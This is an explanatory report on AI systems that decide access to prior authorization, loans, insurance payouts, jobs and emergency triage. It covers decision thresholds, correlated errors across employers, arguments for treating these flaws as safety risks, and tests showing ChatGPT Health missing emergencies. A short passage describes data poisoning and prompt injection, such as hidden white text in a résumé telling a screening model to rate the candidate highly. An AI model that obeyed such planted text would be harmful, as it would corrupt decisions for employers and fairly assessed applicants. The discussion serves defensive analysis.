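# AI gatekeepers in health care, credit, insurance, employment and emergency dispatch: failures, manipulation and safeguards

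## How AI systems come to decide who gets care, credit, a payout or a job

A gatekeeping system is software whose output decides, or largely determines, whether a person gets a service, a payment, a job or an emergency response. Health insurers use such software to check whether a plan will pay for a scan, and banks use it to grade loan applicants. Property insurers use it to pick out claims that look fraudulent, employers use it to sort job applications, and some emergency call centers use it to help rank calls. These are consequential decisions, meaning they have a large effect on someone's health, money, work or safety. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026), a study of public attitudes to automated decisions, notes that the European Union's AI Act lists several of them as high-risk uses of AI, including screening job candidates and financial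 decision-making.

Lenders have scored borrowers by computer for decades. Some systems can now also process letters, résumés and recorded calls that a person once had to review.

### The five settings

Prior authorization is approval that a doctor or patient must get from an insurer before a treatment. Without it, the plan may refuse to pay. Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* lists CAT scans, specialty drugs and stomach operations as typical examples.

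In loan underwriting, a lender decides whether to lend to an applicant, how much and at what interest rate, based mostly on records of income, debt and past repayment.

After a loss, the insurer's software checks each incoming claim for signs of fraud and refers some claims to an investigator. The claimant usually waits for the money during the investigation.

Applicant tracking software is the database in which an employer collects job applications. Many versions also filter, score or rank the applicants.

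In an emergency call center (a 911 center in the United States), a call-taker questions the caller, sets a priority and sends help. Software may transcribe the call, suggest the priority or handle calls that do not seem urgent.

### One request, step by step

A doctor might order an MRI scan for a patient who has had back pain for months. If the patient's health plan requires prior authorization, the doctor's office sends the insurer a form with a procedure code and a diagnosis code, and attaches several pages of notes, perhaps as a scanned fax.

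The first step is to extract usable data from that bundle. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) describes several tools for this that US health insurers reported to state regulators. Some check whether the medical record is complete, some pull information from scanned documents, and some compare the record with the clinical criteria for the treatment. A mistake at this stage affects every later step. If the software misses the line about six weeks of physiotherapy, the later steps assess the request as if the patient never had it.

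Next the system produces a score or a recommendation. Suppose it gives the MRI request 0.85, its estimate of the probability that the request meets the plan's criteria. Someone at the insurer has to choose the decision threshold, the score at which the system's answer changes from no to yes. With a threshold of 0.8, the system approves this request at once, but with a threshold of 0.9, it sends the request to a nurse.

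Any threshold leaves two kinds of error: wrongful denials, which refuse people who met the criteria, and wrongful approvals, which accept people who did not. Raising the threshold produces more wrongful denials and fewer wrongful approvals. The choice of threshold therefore depends on how many times worse the organization considers one kind of error than the other, which varies greatly between settings. An insurer that approves an unneeded scan loses the price of the scan, but if an emergency call center mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, the caller may die.

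A person may then check the system's recommendation, before or after it takes effect. This is called human review, and people who face these decisions tend to want it. Bosri and colleagues presented 777 people in the United States with four scenarios (insurance premiums, hiring, prison sentences and mortgage rates), and in three of them participants significantly preferred a human decision-maker. Participants cited human judgment, an understanding of context, and attention to things that can't be reduced to numbers. Their preference does not show whether reviewers actually provide these things.

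If the insurer refuses, the patient may appeal. The appeal is easier to win if the patient knows what data the insurer used and can correct it. Only 36% of the insurers in Humphreys's survey told consumers more about the data behind prior authorization than US credit-reporting law requires, and only 44% let consumers correct such data when that law did not already give them the right. A rejected job applicant seldom has anyone to appeal to, and in emergency dispatch an appeal cannot undo a delay in sending an ambulance.

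### Rules, scores and language models

Three sorts of software do the work in the middle of this pipeline, and they differ in what they read.

A fixed rule is a condition that a person wrote down, such as "approve this scan if the file shows six weeks of physiotherapy." It uses only coded fields (procedure, diagnosis, dates). Anyone with the rulebook can work out why the rule gave a particular answer and see when it fits a case badly.

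A statistical score also uses fields, sometimes hundreds of them, but a computer estimates their weights from past cases, such as which borrowers repaid or which claims turned out to be fraudulent, instead of a person setting them by hand. The simplest scores add up weighted factors. Others combine many small models or use neural networks, which can also process images. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) lists data on roofs and defects found in photographs among the inputs to US home insurers' underwriting models. Statistical scores repeat any flaws in the past cases. If investigators used to examine claims from one district more closely, they found more fraud there, and the model will rate claims as riskier simply for coming from that district.

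A language model, the technology behind chatbots, can read free text such as a doctor's letter, a résumé or the transcript of an emergency call, and return a summary, a grade or a recommendation with reasons. The model generates the reasons too, and they do not necessarily describe how it reached its answer.

Real systems often mix all three. A language model might extract the facts, a statistical model score them, and a fixed rule apply the threshold. European insurers seem to be starting at the reading end: the uses that XBRL International's *Insurers moving fast on GenAI with guardrails in place* (2026) mentions are internal ones such as data extraction, document processing and support for underwriters. The next move may be toward systems that act. In a presentation to US insurance regulators, whose minutes the NAIC (2026) published, Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best described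 a shift from predictive to generative to "action-oriented" workflows. (The NAIC is the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body through which US state insurance regulators set common standards.)

### Failure and manipulation

A failure is a wrong output that nobody intended, while manipulation is deliberately causing a wrong output by shaping what the system reads. A vulnerability is a property of the system that makes either possible, and the same vulnerability can allow both. For example, a prior authorization model might rely heavily on the phrase "failed conservative treatment." The model could then fail by wrongly denying a request from a doctor who describes the same history in other words, and a clinic that learns about the phrase could manipulate the model by pasting it into every letter.

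Bosri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. In evasion, someone alters the input to force a wrong answer, for instance to get a loan that the lender would otherwise refuse. In poisoning, someone plants bad records in the model's training data. Their example of poisoning is a hiring manager who gets certain applicants scored above others, which shows that people inside an organization can manipulate its system, not only those applying to it.

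Language models can also be manipulated through prompt injection, which is text placed in a document to make a model that reads it depart from its task. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likens this to phishing, with the model as the target and a third party slipping instructions into material the model is handling for someone else. In hiring, that third party could be an applicant who adds a line of white text on a white background to a résumé, telling the employer's model to rate the candidate highly. A fixed rule that looks only at years of experience would not process that line. A language model is useful here because it can read free text, but that ability also makes it vulnerable.

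### When advice amounts to a decision

Companies often describe these tools as advisory because a person makes the final decision. That description is sometimes fair, but a tool can settle the outcome in several ways without issuing a refusal.

One way AI systems decide cases is by ranking applicants. A recruiter with 500 applications and time for 50 will read the top 50. No one reads the other 450, so the ranking decides those cases as surely as a refusal would, even though nobody rejected them.

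AI systems can also affect people by changing how long they wait. Gaffney found that home insurers used fraud models mostly to refer claims for further investigation, and that most of those models assisted a human decision. A referral doesn't deny the claim, but a family with a burned kitchen may have to wait for an investigator before they receive any money. In an emergency call center, the decision is where to place each call in the queue.

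Insurers told state regulators that new data standards and AI tools should raise the share of approvals they give within minutes, for complete prior authorization files, from about 20% to 80% in 2027, according to Word & Brown. If they succeed, most patients will be better off. Human reviewers will then get the requests that the software did not approve, and they will know this when they open each file. So even a system that cannot deny requests determines which patients wait and affects how reviewers see them.

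That last effect overlaps with automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. A reviewer can accept a recommendation with a click, but overriding it takes time and often a written justification, and reviewers with long queues have little time to spare.

US insurance regulators are building a tool for examining how insurers use AI. The ACLI, a trade association of life insurers, suggested leaving out algorithms that do not make autonomous decisions. The regulators declined because such systems still influence decisions, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). This seems right, and the home insurance survey suggests that the line between making a decision and influencing one is blurred in practice. Gaffney's summary puts "automated denial" and inputs into denials by humans in a single category, which was among the main uses of AI in underwriting.

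### How widely organizations use these tools

The most detailed figures on AI use come from health insurance. In a survey by 16 US states between November 2024 and January 2025, 84% of 93 health insurers said they already used AI, broadly defined to include older statistical models (NAIC, 2025). Among insurers selling individual policies, 71% were using or exploring AI for utilization management (checking whether care is necessary and appropriate) and 68% for prior authorization approvals, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

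That second figure includes insurers that were only exploring AI, which raises it considerably. When Humphreys looked at models in production, prior authorization came last of ten business areas, at 29%, against 70% for fraud detection. Of 76 companies that sold individual policies, 52 reported AI for approving prior authorization requests and only 9 for denying them. These answers are now almost two years old. More recently, PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) describes health insurers shifting AI from processing claims after treatment to deciding which treatments to approve.

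The official figures for property insurance are even older. The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* page, last updated in April 2026, relies on surveys from 2022 and 2023. In those surveys, 88% of car insurers and 70% of home insurers were using AI or planning to use or explore it. Among the home insurers, Gaffney put AI use at 54% for claims, 47% for underwriting and 42% for fraud detection.

Newer industry surveys disagree on how many insurers use AI to detect fraud. *Insurers See Gains from Advanced Analytics and AI Use* summarizes a survey by the broker WTW in which 33% of insurers used advanced analytics to detect fraud and 14% processed some claims from start to finish without a person. Verisk's *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* reports that 65% of insurers use outside suppliers' AI tools to spot suspicious claims. Verisk sells anti-fraud software, and its *State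 of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) surveyed 300 US claims professionals, several of whom may work for the same company. WTW's 33% is probably the safer guide to how many insurers have built fraud-detection models into their claims work. In Europe, the *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers were using generative AI (the kind that produces text or images), though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

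Lenders' use of AI is harder to isolate because the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, covers banks, insurers and investment firms together. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the responding firms were using AI. Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed AI agents, systems that can carry out a series of steps on their own, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within a year, for steps such as approving customer outcomes. Software may still decide many loans, because a lender can reject applicants using an ordinary credit score, which is not an agent and so is not counted in that 9%.

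In the same survey, third-party products made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they rated highly material. Several firms can therefore use the same supplier's model to assess the same person.

Employers that use AI in hiring are the hardest to count, because a company needs no licence to recruit. Insurers and banks are licensed, so their supervisors can question them; the health survey relied on the states' powers to examine insurers. General figures on business use of AI are a poor substitute, since they include both companies that draft job advertisements with a chatbot and companies whose software screens out applicants before anyone reads their applications.

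## The argument for treating their flaws as safety risks

Some researchers want organizations to treat flaws in gatekeeping systems the way engineers treat flaws in aircraft or medical devices, by searching for them before use, recording the harm they cause, and planning for system failures. Their reasons come from several bodies of work and combine into an argument with five premises.

1. The harm can be grave. A wrong output can cost someone a treatment, a home, a wage or an ambulance.
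2. One flaw acts on very many people, because an organization runs the same software on every case.
3. Errors are correlated when many institutions use one tool. A person whom the tool misjudges meets the same mistake at each of them.
4. Wrongful denials are hard to see. Nobody finds out whether a refused borrower would have repaid.
5. Interested parties have reason to manipulate the system, because money, jobs and care depend on its output.

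Safety engineering therefore applies to these systems. It includes hazard analysis (working out in advance how the system could hurt someone), testing before use, incident reports, and a safe fallback that protects people when the system breaks down or is unsure. For example, if a fax for an MRI request is unreadable, the system might send it to a nurse instead of counting the missing pages against the patient.

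The premises give a reason to want such methods, but they don't establish whether the methods work as well on refusals as on crashes, which has to be tested.

### Who makes the argument

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three problems from a well-known list of technical AI safety problems with real cases. The list defines an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind but the resulting system "produced harmful and unexpected results." The paper's cases include a self-driving Uber that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, and IBM's Watson cancer adviser, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million. US investigators blamed the Uber crash on the company's "inadequate safety culture." Managers could review how the test drivers behaved but rarely did. None of the cases is a refusal by a gatekeeper, but the paper supports the more general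 claim that AI failures come from organizations as much as from code. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) continues this argument in a reply to the International AI Safety Report.

The mathematician and algorithm auditor Cathy O'Neil applies the idea to gatekeepers directly. She told a US Senate forum that AI systems will always make mistakes, and that these can do enormous harm because the systems work at scale. In *Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023), she says auditors start by asking the people affected, "For whom could this fail?" She compares the rest of the job to flying. Engineers test a plane before it leaves the factory, but pilots still need a cockpit with a gauge, marked with a red line, for each main way the plane could fail. For a lender, one gauge might show the gap in average interest rates between racial groups.

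The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society of computer scientists, published a brief on safer algorithmic systems that also takes civil aviation as its model. Its lead author, Ben Shneiderman, told VentureBeat that the consequential decisions needing such care include hiring and firing, as well as medical and transport uses. He described this as a shift from AI ethics to practical measures. In a 2023 essay for The Conversation, the information systems researcher Anjana Susarla called work on everyday algorithms "AI safety in the here and now" and contrasted it with speculative risks from human-level AI.

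### Five employers and one applicant

The least familiar part of the argument is correlated error: organizations that use the same tool can make the same mistakes. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If all five use one tool that always gives the same answer, the chance is 30%, more than 120 times as high.

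With 1,000 such applicants, the five employers make about 1,500 wrongful rejections in 5,000 decisions, whether or not they share a tool. If their errors are independent, about two applicants are wrongly rejected by all five employers and 168 by none. If they share the tool, 300 are wrongly rejected by all five and 700 by none. The shared tool is no less accurate, but its errors fall on fewer people, and an audit of any single employer would show the same 30% wrongful rejection rate in both cases.

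Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned this comparison into a measure. They divide the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share that independent errors would produce. A result of 1 means that these shared failures are no more common than chance would produce; the five employers with a shared tool score about 123. The basic formula assumes that each person meets every decision-maker exactly once. Job seekers don't, so the paper also gives a more general version. In experiments on standard datasets, models that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Building on the same large base model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it.

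Engineers call this kind of problem common-cause failure. Two backup pumps give little protection if they run off one power line, and a second employer or lender gives little protection to someone the first one misjudged if it makes the same errors. The comparison holds only where people can apply elsewhere. A patient usually has one insurer and a 911 caller has one call center, so errors shared between institutions matter less to them. Errors repeated within an institution could matter more. If an insurer uses the same model to handle a request and its appeal, the appeal is likely to repeat any mistake.

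### Evidence from real and simulated hiring

Employers' real hiring decisions fall somewhere between fully independent and identical. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Applicants played online games, and models built for the various positions used the results to label them "recommend" or "do not recommend." The vendor reused a person's game results for 330 days.

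On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If rejections were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected for all four, but 10% were. The 3% is approximate because positions differ, but the study's more careful benchmark was also below the observed rate for every number of applications. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 20 people, were rejected for all ten. The researchers also reanalyzed an experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies with no common screening vendor. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as chance predicts.

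The study did not measure how good the applicants were. Some of the people whom every model rejected may have been poor candidates for every job they tried, so the figures don't establish that the repeated rejections were wrongful. Applying more widely reduced the risk of being rejected everywhere. When the vendor ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

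Buying from different suppliers may not restore independence either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied language models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers then simulated 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Random ranking would have shut out only 0.3%, though some of that gap is to be expected, because sensible employers ought to agree about some weak applicants.

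*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) partly separated shared good judgment from shared error, which is hard to do. The study had ten open models choose between pairs of realistic job profiles, and compared each model before and after post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Post-training made the models better at matching skills to jobs, but it also raised the share of applicants rejected by all ten from 5.6% to 17.3%. That share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. Differences in skill can't explain this gap, because the researchers signaled group only by changing the name and graduation date on otherwise identical profiles. Most of the gap came from a bias against older applicants.

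### Does a shared tool shut out more people?

A weakness of the five-employer example is that it leaves out who gets the jobs instead. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without work whether or not firms share an algorithm. If they share one, the first firm hires the top-ranked candidate and the next hires the runner-up. They argue that roughly the same should hold for lending, because lenders have a certain amount of money to lend. They also see an advantage in a single tool, because discrimination is easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one ranking.

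This is a good reply, and it narrows the premise. A shared tool changes who bears the errors, and perhaps for how long, more than it changes how many people lose out. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that it would reject the same people year after year, since any decent algorithm takes account of new experience and credentials. But their model assumes that firms rank everybody and work down the list, whereas the pymetrics models used a cutoff, and applicants below it probably never reached a recruiter. The reply also doesn't carry over to health insurance, where wrongly refusing one patient a scan doesn't give it to the next patient in line. Hedden and Raghavan leave open whether their argument applies to medicine.

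Employers can also lose from sharing an algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own human ranking of the candidates or a common algorithm that is more accurate. Under certain conditions, each firm does best by choosing the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the average quality of the two hires is lower than if both had used their own rankings. This happens because, when both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take the algorithm's second choice, including any mistakes in the ranking. With its own ranking, that firm would assess the remaining candidates independently, which can improve its hire by more than the algorithm's extra accuracy would.

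The paradox disappears if the algorithm is far better than the humans. It also depends on human rankings being independent, which Hedden and Raghavan doubt because hiring managers tend to overrate good-looking candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that sharing an algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. So the expected loss to employers looks modest. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention applicants whom every employer rejects, but their model does not cover that harm.

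### Errors that leave no record

A lender that checks its model only against its own loan records can see which borrowers defaulted, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. Tuning the model on those records can reduce defaults while wrongful denials accumulate undetected.

The gap can also mislead a model about people who are in the data. Susarla describes a neural network that linked asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Hospitals had been treating asthmatic patients more aggressively, so more of them survived. The records could not show what would have happened to those patients without the extra care. A hospital that used the model to allocate beds would have given asthmatic patients lower priority, with possibly fatal results.

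Hedden and Raghavan think a version of this problem may be the most compelling objection to shared algorithms. If the first few recruiters skip a candidate's profile, a platform may take that as a sign of poor quality and stop showing the profile, so the candidate never gets a chance to prove the platform wrong. In their simulations, several independent algorithms identified the best option more often than one shared algorithm, because each made its own early mistakes. A shared algorithm that pooled everyone's information did about as well, though building one may not be practical.

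Hedden and Raghavan discuss a model in which manipulation works best when there is a single evaluation to target. They reply that an applicant in a market with varied tools might still pick one employer and game its tool, and that a score averaged over many tools would be harder to game. In either case, someone has a financial incentive to raise the score.

### Should "safety" be kept for catastrophes?

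Many people in AI safety worry mainly about disasters, such as an AI system that helps someone build a weapon or escapes human control. They can fairly object that the word "safety" stops being useful if it also covers a rejected job application. Money and attention are limited, and a label that fits every harm doesn't help anyone decide what to do first. There is some support for this objection in safety standards. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) preferred an international safety standard to a general business-risk standard because the safety standard suits settings where protecting life and physical integrity comes first.

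That same standard, however, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, and Ziosi and colleagues include biased outputs that deepen inequality among AI's safety risks. The definition of an accident that Raji and Dobbe quote, which comes from technical AI safety research, also sets no minimum severity. Ranking risks by severity addresses the worry about priorities better than restricting what counts as a safety risk. An organization can rank a missed heart attack far above a lost job interview and spend accordingly.

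The objection still has some force for jobs and small loans. A single rejection there usually does modest harm that becomes serious when repeated, so the case for calling it a safety matter depends heavily on errors being correlated. In emergency dispatch and medical care, one error can kill, so flaws there are safety risks in the ordinary sense.

### What existing law already covers

Discrimination, consumer protection and malpractice law cover many of these harms. Courts can award compensation, which a hazard analysis cannot do, and a company might use extensive safety paperwork to argue that nobody was at fault. O'Neil's own statement cites a Justice Department suit over Meta's housing advertisements that ended in a settlement with deadlines for reducing bias, a Colorado statute on insurers' algorithms, and New York City's requirement of yearly bias audits for hiring tools.

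But a lawsuit needs someone who knows that a system wronged them, and refused people seldom find out. Discrimination law also protects only particular traits. A tool that misread two-column résumés would reject the same applicants at every employer that used it, without singling out any race, sex or age group. The 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues makes this point about repeated rejection in general, and adds that the workforce data US agencies collect does not let them follow one applicant across employers.

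A deeper reason to want both is that safety engineering works best when the operator loses from an accident, as an airline does from a crash. An insurer that wrongly refuses a scan saves the price of the scan unless the patient appeals. Raji and Dobbe describe a similar conflict at Netflix, which was sued after releasing viewing records to improve its recommendations. They doubt Netflix would have compromised as readily if privacy law had not given subscribers a claim. Without some liability, a company may have little reason to fix the flaws that hazard analysis finds.

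### Are human decision-makers any better?

People get tired, hold prejudices and decide similar cases differently, and the human record in hiring is poor. If a model makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces, delaying it for tests the staff never had to pass causes more wrongful denials in the meantime. This is probably the most serious objection, and its main point is correct. The software should be compared with the process it replaces rather than with a perfect process, which was never available.

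A lower error rate still doesn't settle the matter. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that people and machines fail in different ways, and that companies built their controls for people. A manager can give a loan officer loose instructions and rely on common sense to fill the gaps, and an auditor can ask the officer why she refused someone. A model needs a precisely stated objective, and it may follow rules that no auditor can read. It also lacks the discretion a clerk might have used to rescue an unusual case. An average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Depending on that distribution, the same 30% error rate can leave either two or 300 applicants in 1,000 without a chance.

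A human fallback is still not safe by default. In a fatal 2016 Tesla crash, which Raji and Dobbe also examine, the driver could have overridden the car but did not. Investigators named overreliance on automation among the causes.

### Safety and security

Safety engineers deal mainly with failures, and security engineers with manipulation. Their methods differ because attackers adapt. Suppose a certain phrase makes a résumé screener give far too high a score, and one application in 10,000 contains it. The risk is small as long as the phrase appears only by chance. Once applicants hear about it, a third of applications could contain it, and the employer can no longer use the old frequency to estimate the risk.

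The two disciplines can also recommend opposite remedies. Accident investigators publish what they find so that others can learn from it, while security teams often keep a weakness secret until they have fixed it. Copying aviation's safe fallbacks too closely could also make a system easy to cheat. If an insurer pays small claims automatically whenever its fraud model is offline, honest claimants get their money on time, but fraudsters gain a reason to knock the model offline.

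The objection is therefore right about methods, and the argument's conclusion should include security engineering as well as safety engineering. The two should still be handled together, because the same vulnerability often allows both accidents and attacks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit research group, has said that the guardrails of generative AI are "deeply lacking" for high-stakes decisions and easy to compromise, whether on purpose or by accident. She was speaking of military and surveillance uses, but insurers and employers are buying the same kind of model. The Association for Computing Machinery's brief already borrows two practices from cybersecurity: red teams, in which experts try to break a system, and bug bounties, which reward people who report serious errors. Ziosi and colleagues also want risk planning to cover foreseeable misuse, although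 they consider the methods for anticipating it immature.

A shared list of hazards matters most when a defense against one hazard worsens another. For example, to stop clinics from pasting in phrases that make approval more likely, an insurer might set its model to require more proof. The model would then be more likely to wrongly deny patients whose doctors wrote honestly.

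## Medical triage and hospital risk scores: tests on written cases and patient records

Researchers can test medical software without putting patients at risk by giving it written cases for which doctors have agreed on the right answer, or by comparing its scores with the records of patients whose outcomes are known. Both methods have exposed serious errors, although each leaves out something that matters in real use.

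### The ChatGPT Health test

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Two days later, researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York began testing its advice on how urgently someone needs care (triage). If the chatbot wrongly tells someone to wait, they may reach the hospital too late, even though it can't refuse them treatment.

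*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbot on 30 medical scenarios written by clinicians, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, while the other added laboratory results, vital signs and examination findings. The team then made 16 variants of each version, for a total of 960 prompts, by changing four details: the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. The chatbot had to answer each prompt with one of four letters, which stood for monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency room now.

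Three physicians independently set the right answers, using guidelines from 56 professional societies. Their agreement was very high, at 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. If the evidence supported only one level of urgency, the case counted as clear. If two neighboring levels were both reasonable, the researchers accepted either. Half the cases turned out to be clear, with these results:

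| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The chatbot did well with moderately urgent cases and badly with the least and most urgent ones. In every emergency it missed, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

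One of these emergencies involved a 36-year-old whose asthma attack had lasted 12 hours despite four uses of an inhaler. In one version of the case, the test results, including raised carbon dioxide, pointed to impending respiratory failure. The chatbot's explanations often mentioned that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In some responses, the chatbot described the raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign but still advised waiting.

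Reassurance from family or friends made no significant difference in clear cases. In borderline cases, the chatbot departed from its usual recommendation in 13.3% of answers with reassurance, compared with 3.3% without it. The patient's race and sex had no statistically significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out a large one. The estimated odds of a dangerously low rating were about twice as high for Black patients as for white patients, with a margin of error from half as high to more than seven times as high.

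The researchers also tested a safeguard, a banner that directs suicidal users to a crisis line. It appeared for only four of 14 versions of cases describing suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had thought of a method, it appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal results. Normal laboratory results do not indicate whether someone is suicidal, so irrelevant text seems to have stopped the banner from appearing.

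### How much the 48% shows

The 48% figure is based on 64 answers to variants of just two scenarios. The chatbot underrated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in five of 32. It would have scored 84% on the diabetes case alone.

When a reviewer for the journal questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. The chatbot got all 128 variants right. Pooling the six scenarios gives 83% correct, but that isn't a reliable estimate either, because it depends on how many easy cases the researchers added. They also ran the extra cases more than two weeks later, by which time OpenAI may have changed the model. The same reviewer pointed out in the published review file that the variants hardly affected the answers, so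 the study's 960 runs did not amount to 960 separate tests.

The test therefore can't establish how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. It does show that the tool repeatedly failed on a patient who was getting worse but did not yet look desperately ill. That is a serious flaw in triage, because such a patient needs a chatbot's advice more than one with obvious stroke symptoms does.

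### Does the answer format cause the errors?

The prompts told the chatbot to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue that such instructions caused many of the apparent failures. They gave five general-purpose models an asthma case 25 times with lettered options and 25 times with freedom to answer in prose. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of the lettered trials and in every prose trial. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

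That effect is large, but their other results are less consistent. Across all 17 scenarios, writing the cases as ordinary patient messages and dropping the exam-style instructions raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%. When they ran the original study's own prompts, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency room in all 16 variants of each missed scenario, even though it had to answer with a letter. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only seven of 16 asthma variants and nine of 16 diabetes variants. Two of the tested models also graded the prose answers, and the team could not test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. The format clearly matters, but it can help or hurt depending on the model and the case.

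In a follow-up study of three small open models, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) found that answering in prose instead of choosing a letter raised one model's accuracy by 17 percentage points and lowered another's by 10. In both formats, the researchers could tell emergencies from other cases almost perfectly from the model's internal activity as it processed the description. The signal was weaker at the point where the model picked a letter. The models evidently contained information about urgency that their answers did not always reflect.

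### The probability at which to refer a patient

A triage recommendation combines an estimate of how likely an emergency is with a judgment about how much risk to accept. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated the two by reanalyzing the ChatGPT Health cases. They asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, whether the patient should go to the emergency room.

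Standard decision theory connects the two answers. Let *p* be the probability of an emergency. Count the cost of an unnecessary referral as 1 and the cost of a missed emergency as *r*. The number *r* is the cost ratio, or how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary trip. Referring the patient has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, because the trip is wasted only if there is no emergency. Not referring the patient has an expected cost of *p* × *r*. Referral is therefore the better choice when

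*p* × *r* > 1 − *p*, which rearranges to *p* > 1/(1 + *r*).

If both errors are equally bad (*r* = 1), the threshold is 50%. It falls to about 17% when a missed emergency is five times as bad as an unnecessary trip, and to about 9% when it is ten times as bad. If an unnecessary trip is ten times as bad as a missed emergency, the threshold rises to about 91%.

Suppose 100 patients each have a 12% chance of an emergency, so about 12 of them need urgent care. Referring everyone causes 88 unnecessary trips. Referring nobody misses 12 emergencies, which is as bad as 60 unnecessary trips if *r* is 5 and 120 if *r* is 10. Two doctors who agree on the medical facts could therefore give these patients opposite advice if one sets *r* at 5 and the other at 10.

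No single value of *r* is right for every setting. Yamin and colleagues note that a crowded city hospital and a parent worried about a child at midnight could reasonably choose different values. The formula also weights every missed emergency equally, although a few hours' delay does more harm in some conditions than in others.

### Why good rankings led to different decisions

For their main comparison, Yamin and colleagues excluded 384 prompts for which the physicians had accepted either the emergency room or a doctor's visit within 48 hours. Of the remaining 576 prompts, 64 described emergencies. The researchers used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well each model ranked these prompts. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect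 ranking scores 1.

The models whose curves they compared, from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, scored between 0.95 and 0.99. One was GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on in January. Yet ChatGPT Health had caught only about 48% of the emergencies, while sending about 10% of the other patients to the emergency room. By default, the models from the other families caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and unnecessarily referred 12% to 28% of the other patients.

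Such differences are possible because the AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Two models could rank everyone identically, but if one refers patients with an estimated risk above 10% and the other only those above 60%, the second will miss many more emergencies. Yamin and colleagues concluded that much of the chatbot's poor performance came from how it turned estimates into advice.

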